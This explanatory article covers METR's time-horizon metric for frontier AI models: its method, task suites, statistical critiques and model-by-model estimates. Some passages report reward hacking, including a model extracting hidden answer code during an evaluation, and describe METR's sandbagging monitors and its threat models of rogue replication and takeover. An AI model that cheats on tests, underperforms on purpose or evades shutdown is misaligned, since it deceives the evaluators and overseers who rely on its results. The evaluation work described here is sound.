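# METR's Time Horizon Estimates in Pre-Deployment Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

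## What a 50% time horizon is and why an outside evaluator reports it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, some of them before their public release. Since 2025, it has often summarized the results as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours. METR's 2024 reports used other summaries of how much a model could do on its own.

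### METR and the question behind its tests

METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. Its co-founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked on safety research at OpenAI. Donations cover most of its costs. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it free use of their models.

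In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The evaluator depends on the developer for access, which is usually brief. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and then had the chance to edit METR's summary, as METR (2026) disclosed when it published the text that September. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, included a confidentiality agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote. METR understood this review as a check for trade secrets and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the arrangement for "robust formal oversight".

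In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether models of this kind could cause either of two dangers. The first is the automation of AI research, which METR defines as AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise making capabilities grow rapidly. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the money and computers it needs to run without people, and evades shutdown. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover, and thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low as long as AI systems lack the abilities for either. Both could happen before a model's public release, since a developer can use a model internally for months. METR therefore also tried to put an upper limit on the capabilities of models OpenAI might build over the following six months. By September 2026 the question was more immediate, and METR asked whether Claude Opus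 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

An ordinary test score does little to answer questions like these. If a model solves 60% of the problems in a collection, that percentage depends on who chose the problems and how hard they made them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, describes two other problems with existing benchmarks. Models soon solve nearly everything in them, and no common scale connects one benchmark with another, so there was no good way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Human working time provides such a scale. The paper places GPT-2 at two seconds and OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and an evaluator can extend the trend to estimate what may come in six months.

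### What "half the time" means

Suppose a restaurant tests an apprentice on dishes after timing how long the head cook takes to make each one. She nearly always manages the ten-minute dishes, gets about half of the one-hour dishes right, and fails at almost everything that takes the head cook a day. Her 50% time horizon is one hour. It stays at one hour whether she needs fifteen minutes or a whole afternoon for a one-hour dish, because the calculation uses only the head cook's times.

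METR does the same with software. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take when they succeed, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to find the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the same measure at 80% predicted success. It is always shorter, by a factor of four to six in Kwa and colleagues' findings.

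A model that succeeds "half the time" on two-hour tasks solves some of them on every attempt, some on none, and others on only some attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its public chart, gives the example of GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, which had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

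This matters when retrying a failed task. If GPT-5 succeeds on half of its attempts at the mixed third, its overall chance at a task of this length is one in two. But once it has failed a task, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is only one in six, because most failures come from tasks it never solves. Different models also tend to fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues put the average correlation between models' successes at about 0.73, so human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI.

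### Common misreadings

METR's chart of horizons over time has reached investors and newspapers, and MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star. A January note by one of the paper's main authors described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. AI agents (models equipped to act on a computer) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, METR explains, largely because they look less up and often write a program in one go.

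METR has in mind serial work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up and finish in an hour.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at processing images. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most paid work because they are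 self-contained, they have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR observed that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

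The people METR times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from universities in the world's top 100, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors work on a small set of issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, which supports METR's choice of comparison. A manager who reads "two hours" as two hours of work by an employee who already knows the project will therefore overrate the model, possibly by a lot.

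A model with a given time horizon also can't necessarily be relied on for every shorter task. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR cannot say how long a task could be at that level of reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones, and its first suite had 170 tasks in total.

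A tenfold rise in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises.

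### Where the tasks come from

METR measures a horizon on a fixed set of tasks called a task suite. The original suite, TH1, dates from March 2025 and draws on three sources.

The shortest tasks are the 66 in SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), each a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick out the shell script, a file of commands for the computer to run, from four file names, which takes people about three seconds. METR would learn nothing about a current model from such tasks, but it needed them to estimate a meaningful horizon for the models of 2019 to 2022.

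HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 more varied tasks, from one minute to 30 hours long. In a typical task, which takes a person 56 minutes, the programmer receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a script to do it. RE-Bench contributed seven problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. In one, the embeddings of a small language model (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) have been shuffled, and the task is to recover as much of the model's former performance as possible.

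METR expanded this suite into TH1.1 in January 2026. By May the suite was approaching saturation, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best models failed, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. A new suite, TH2, followed in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. TH2 adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review.

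### How an evaluation runs

A language model only produces text, so to let it attempt tasks, METR connects it to a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. METR tests this setup on a small practice set, fixes any problems, and then runs six attempts at each task in the main suite, about a thousand attempts in all. Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or part of one). METR allows at least one to two weeks for the whole process.

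Several versions of a model may be in circulation before release, so it matters which checkpoint METR had. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in training. OpenAI gave METR one checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025 and a different one three days later.

After the attempts, reviewers look for cheating, which METR also calls reward hacking. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task by exploiting the scoring or breaking the rules. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in an evaluation that June. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts clear cases of cheating as failures.

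METR reports its best estimate of the horizon with a 95% confidence interval. It obtains the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and attempts from its data and recalculating the horizon for each sample. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then compares the estimate with those for earlier models, usually using the doubling time, which is the time it takes the horizon of the best models to double according to a fitted trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

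METR measured some horizons in these pre-deployment evaluations. It measured others on models that were already public and added those horizons to its chart later, sometimes long after release. The chart has gaps because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. In May 2026 the chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

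## How task attempts become a time horizon

METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time humans take on each task, then reads the model's horizon off that curve. The curve's shape had little effect on the estimate while models failed most of the long tasks, but it matters more for models that solve nearly every task in the suite.

### Human times, scores and weights

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times vary proportionally, so a person is about as likely to take twice the usual time as half of it. They also found that it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does.

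METR left out failed human attempts partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some got bored or were interrupted. The pay also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Leaving these attempts out probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. For 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the human time is an expert's estimate. The RE-Bench problems are all rated at eight hours because everyone who attempted them had that long to get the best score they could.

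The model then makes its six attempts at each task (about eight in the original paper). A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Others are scored on a scale, such as how fast the finished program runs, and need a pass mark. In HCAST, the pass mark is the target the human contractors were trying to reach, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought partial credit overstated the abilities of recent models, since getting half the available points is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

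Finally, METR weights the tasks. They come in families, such as crossword puzzles to construct on grids of different sizes, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. A task from a family of *n* tasks therefore gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so sixteen crosswords together count as much as four unrelated tasks. METR has found that dropping these weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

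### The formula

METR assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, depends on the human time of the task, *t*, in the following way:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation finds a horizon, *h*, and a slope, β, for each model. When a task's human time equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

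Kwa and colleagues write the formula with "log" and do not give a base. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in October 2026, use base 2. The choice of base changes the value of β but not the horizon. Base 2 is convenient because each doubling of task length then reduces the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of e^β.

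The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. It can therefore calculate a model's horizon from that model's attempts alone, and testing a new model does not change the horizons of older ones.

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual results most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For each task, it calculates

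w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where *w* is the weight, *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and ln is the natural logarithm. It adds these up over all tasks and finds the pair of values with the highest total.

The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386/β doublings below the 50% horizon. The steeper the curve, the closer the two horizons are.

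### Working backwards from a published result

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which together determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 5.4 times the 80% horizon, or 2.43 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.386 between 80% and 50%, so the slope is about 0.57 per doubling. Each doubling in task length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about 43%.

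A 15-minute task is 3.43 doublings shorter than the horizon. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 1.96, so this model's success rate on METR's curve is σ(1.96), or about 88%. An 8-hour task is 1.57 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives −0.89 and a success rate of about 29%. Both percentages are approximate because METR rounded the 80% horizon and gave it a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes.

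Researchers differ on what the 80% figure describes. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, points out that "80% success" could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% but not at 80%, where unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss thinks METR roughly follows the average-difficulty definition. But METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, which seems closer to the random-task definition, the one Nguyen and Fithian use.

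### How failing an easy task can raise the horizon

Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that assigns a high probability to an outcome that doesn't happen. When a model fails a task, the total log-likelihood falls by 0.69 if the curve gave the model a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it gave the model a 99.9% chance.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With the slope worked out above, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should succeed at a three-second task 99.9% of the time. Models occasionally fail tasks like this, and even a 90% success rate where the curve predicts 99.9% has a large effect on the fit. Only a shallower slope can make such failures less improbable under the curve. The results on medium-length tasks hold the middle of the curve roughly in place, so flattening it lowers the predictions for short tasks and raises them for long ones. For a strong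 model, this shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon.

METR demonstrated this in a note of 20 March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon on its chart at the time. It changed the data to count every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the far end of the model's curve.

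### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation flattened the curves further. To fit *h* and β, the software maximized 10 times the likelihood total minus β², rather than the likelihood total alone. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise in the data. Here it favoured slopes close to zero, and at a slope of zero, task length would make no difference to the model's chance of success.

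The penalty generally lowered models' 80% horizons. It tended to lower 50% horizons for weak models and raise them for strong ones. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, although some of their 80% horizons moved by more. METR kept the penalty in the code but made its effect negligible by increasing the multiplier from 10 to 100,000.

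METR had published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November, so the slope of 0.57 is probably a little too shallow.

### Other curves through the same results

In the March note, METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Several were designed to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had a predicted 1-in-200 chance of failure. Another used a curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Two minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, which limits the effect of a confident error. Under this measure, a failure on a task with near-certain predicted success counts at most four times as much as a failure on an even-odds task. Four methods used no fixed formula. The simplest took a rolling average of success rates over tasks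 within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of them brought the two horizons closer together. For recent models, they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results generally stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, which were very wide. METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

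METR tested each method by fitting the curve to all but one family of tasks, predicting the model's success on the omitted family, and repeating this for every family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this version would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. The 12-hour figure therefore depends heavily on a slope that METR could not estimate well. Estimates for earlier models were generally less sensitive to the choice of method.

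In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong writer shash42 made a broader objection, arguing that METR's steady doubling across models follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. This is partly right, because the suite's task lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale, so a model that solves a few more tasks than its predecessor tends to have a horizon longer by some multiple. But the formula does not determine how soon the next improvement comes. Nguyen and Fithian note that the calculation does not use release dates, and they treat the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

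### When equal multiples are unequal steps

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on TH1.1, with the single-slope logistic curve as the baseline.

In their first statistical model, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a flexible function of log₂ *t*. Their spline can bend but never go down, so a longer task can never count as easier. METR had tried splines in its March note, but it fitted a separate one to each AI system, and the splines did no better than the single-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 systems, so they could use every system's results to estimate how difficulty changes with human time.

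Their second model is closer to traditional item response theory. It estimates a separate difficulty for each task from how all the systems performed on it, and the spline gives the expected difficulty for a task of that length. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to turn out the same way. If attempts were independent, the single-slope curve would imply that about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A sixth or eighth attempt therefore adds much less information than the first, so the second model gives it less weight.

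Both models predicted results on unseen task families better than the single-slope curve did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The differences for individual systems were mostly inconclusive, and the strongest evidence came from combining results across systems.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes would have similar chances of success at every task length, although they are far apart on METR's logarithmic chart.

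This mainly affects older models on the chart. The largest changes were for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves were almost identical to the single-slope curve, so the hours-long horizons of the latest models change little.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each system an ability score that does not depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than the pair's own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of relative ability on these tasks even where the conversion into minutes is off. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it is unknown whether the conversion stays close to a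 straight line beyond that point. This matters more for TH2, which has longer tasks.

### Ord's half-life

None of these curves explains why longer tasks are harder. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason: an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute of the task, counted in human time. Success would then decline like the radioactivity of a sample:

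p = 2^(−t/h)

On Ord's curve, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If the agent has an even chance of completing a one-day task, it has a one-in-four chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days. One would expect this if a long task were a chain of small steps, any of which could ruin the attempt, and if agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord's curve needs only one value per model, while METR's needs two. He judged by eye that his curve fitted the published results about as well as METR's.

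If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's account, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322. METR's formula allows any ratio below one, because METR estimates the slope from the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.322 within the margin of error. METR's later results allow further comparisons. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in the table is derived from the March note.

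| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 0.19 | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 30 min | 0.19 | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

All four ratios are below 0.322, and the gap is largest for the strongest model. Real success rates start to drop on shorter tasks than Ord's curve predicts, and then decline more gradually. A constant failure rate would give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 13% chance of success on an 8-hour task, while METR's curve gives 29%.

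This counts against the simplest version of Ord's account, though less than the table suggests. The four models attempted many of the same tasks, so their ratios are not independent evidence. METR calculated the first three ratios before it corrected the regularization mistake, which had pushed 80% horizons down. It calculated the ratio for Opus 4.6 after the correction, but the model's failures on short tasks distort that ratio. When METR counted all tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the ratio rose above 0.2.

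Ord also anticipated that the combined results might decline more gradually, because some tasks may carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. The riskier tasks would account for most of the early failures, and the longer tasks that agents still solve would tend to be the safer ones. Each task could then have its own constant failure rate even though the average rate over the suite was not constant. The mechanism could therefore still hold, so the ratio alone cannot refute it.

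One of METR's eleven alternatives, the Weibull curve, allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. Ord's curve is the special case in which the rate stays the same. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's logistic curve. A Weibull curve drawn through the two published horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a falling failure rate and gives a 24% chance of success at 8 hours, much closer to METR's figure than to Ord's.

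The people METR timed also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human results combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline in success rate even if each person had a constant failure rate.

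The choice between the curves matters most at high reliability. With a half-life of 162 minutes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 2 minutes 20 seconds. On METR's curve, it would reach that success rate on tasks of 36 seconds.

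## The estimates, model by model

The longest 50% horizon METR had published for any model rose from about one hour in early April 2025 to at least 16 hours in May 2026. The table lists the main figures in the order METR published them. Figures marked "before release" come from pre-deployment evaluations. METR published those marked "after release" when the model was already public, usually by adding them to its chart.

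| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Suite | Timing | Later revised to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 4, 2025 | 54 min | 28 min – 1 h 34 min | 15 min | TH1 | After release | 1 h |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | about 1 h 30 min | 48 min – 2 h 45 min | — | TH1 | Before release | 2 h 1 min |
| o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | about 1 h 15 min | — | — | TH1 | Before release | — |
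| Claude Opus 4 | mid-2025 | 1 h 26 min | 44 min – 2 h 24 min | — | TH1 | After release | 1 h 41 min |
| Grok 4 | July 20, 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 48 min – 3 h 55 min | — | TH1 | After release | — |
| GPT-5 | August 6, 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min | 26 min | TH1 | Before release | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min – 5 h 50 min | 30 min | TH1 | Before release | 2 h 53 min |
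| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 19, 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min | — | TH1 | After release | 5 h 20 min |
| GPT-5.2 | February 4, 2026 | under 12 h | — | — | TH1.1 | After release | — |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 20, 2026 | under 12 h | — | — | TH1.1 | After release | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 20, 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 5.3 – 66 h (for the revised figure) | 1 h 3 min | TH1.1 | After release | 12 h |
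| GPT-5.4 | April 10, 2026 | — | — | — | TH1.1 | After release | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 8, 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 – 55 h | — | TH1.1 | Added to the chart later | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no robust figure | — | — | TH1.1 | Before release | — |
| Best public models | November 20, 2026 | up to 27 h | — | — | TH2 | After release | — |

Many of the intervals, and the 50% figures for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the second task suite that January and listed old and new estimates side by side. By then, METR's estimates on the old suite had shifted slightly, to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 94 for o3, and the intervals are for these revised estimates. A dash means that the row's source (a report, the list or a log entry) doesn't give the figure, although METR's interactive chart plots both horizons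 for the models it covers. The 12-hour limit for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is based on the chart in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon.

Most of the revisions came with the change of task suite, so it is risky to compare two models without checking which suite METR used for each. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, had a longer horizon than OpenAI's older GPT-5 when METR tested both on the old suite. But it looks weaker in METR's January list, which gives it a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the old suite and GPT-5 one of 3 hours 34 minutes on the new suite. The January figures also predate METR's correction of the regularization mistake.

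### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The newsletter archive dates METR's evaluation report to April 4, the day METR added the model to its chart. METR had access by March 19, because Kwa and colleagues' paper, published that day, included the model. It is unclear whether METR had access before the February release, so the figure is best treated as one for a public model.

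The paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes, while METR's April comparison with o3 used 54 minutes. The estimate stayed close to an hour through the change of task suite and later recalculations, and it was the highest for any model until mid-April.

### o3 and o4-mini

METR published its results for o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released them. According to the system card OpenAI released with the models, METR worked for 15 days and tested earlier checkpoints of both. OpenAI shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret what it found.

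The system card gives time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. METR's chart shows 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Both models had longer time horizons than any other public model METR had tested. According to the card, these results should not be compared directly with METR's previous work because METR had updated its tasks.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as saying that it had run the evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' abilities would produce higher scores. It also said that testing before deployment alone was not enough to manage risk.

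The estimate for o3 later rose by about a third, to 2 hours 1 minute on TH1.1. The new estimate was well inside the old interval, and METR attributes the differences between the two suites' estimates mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. The rise therefore doesn't show that METR's haste had made the first figure too low.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5

METR tested several public models over the following months, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1 hour 26 minutes, slightly below the earlier estimate for o3, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1 hour 15 minutes. On July 20, xAI's Grok 4 received the highest estimate so far, 1 hour 49 minutes, which was not exceeded for about two and a half weeks.

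GPT-5 then had the longest time horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR tested it before release, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation a big step forward in assessing whether a new model, or one that might soon follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. The report does not give the length of METR's access, but it describes two additions to the usual tests.

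METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about what could make a time horizon estimate misleading, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities or knew of a much better way to run it that it hadn't shared with METR. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the measurements.

METR also had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. METR expected this approach to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

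GPT-5 had the longest time horizon for more than three months. Claude Opus 4.1, which METR added to the chart on the same day, had a horizon of 1 hour 54 minutes. METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, with a horizon of 2 hours 2 minutes.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an unusually detailed account of METR's time with the model. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a version with visible reasoning the next day. A second checkpoint arrived on November 7, and METR learned on November 11 that this was the final one. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests.

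Unless the report says otherwise, its results date from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14, two days later, and added the model to its chart on November 19.

Such a quick repeat is possible because the roughly one thousand attempts in an evaluation should take METR about a day if nothing goes wrong. Usually, though, the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some of the attempts. The access periods METR or the developers have disclosed are close to the minimum for a full evaluation: 15 days for o3 and o4-mini, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. A late bug or a change of checkpoint can therefore use up much of the time METR has for investigating surprising results.

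METR considered its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes consistent with the other evidence, which suggested a mild improvement over GPT-5. That evidence included OpenAI's own benchmark scores and two programming projects that METR scored by hand: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. METR expected each project to take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, three of them with the early checkpoint, although it got further than GPT-5 on one attempt at the stargazing program.

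Ten failures are compatible with METR's figure but don't strongly confirm it. The curve through the model's two published horizons predicts a success rate of about 16% on a 20-hour task. Even if the attempts were independent, a model with that success rate would fail all ten about one time in six. A model with a somewhat longer horizon could easily have failed all ten too.

METR also looked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which would make the estimated horizon too short. METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning, using a GPT-5-based monitor on 51 and checking the other 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers dismissed all seven as false alarms. In an earlier test, a GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

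Only 31 of the 81 records came from tasks in the horizon suite. All 31 were from RE-Bench, and 11 of them involved the early checkpoint. OpenAI did not guarantee that it would keep no data from use of the version with visible reasoning. METR requires such a guarantee for its private tasks, which probably explains why it looked at so few records. METR described its evidence against sandbagging as weak.

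METR otherwise relied on OpenAI's statements that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them independently.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the spring of 2026

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest estimate for only a month. On December 19, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 80% longer. A few weeks later, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, rounded the figure to 4 hours 50 minutes and used it to introduce the question of what a horizon means.

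The top of the original interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the best estimate. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks that most affected the original estimate had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, so they provided little evidence of how the model would do on much longer tasks. With the longer tasks in TH1.1, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the top of the interval fell to 12 hours 9 minutes, or 2.3 times the estimate.

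METR's log next lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro on February 3, along with a second entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, presumably because METR remeasured it on the new suite. METR added GPT-5.2 the next day.

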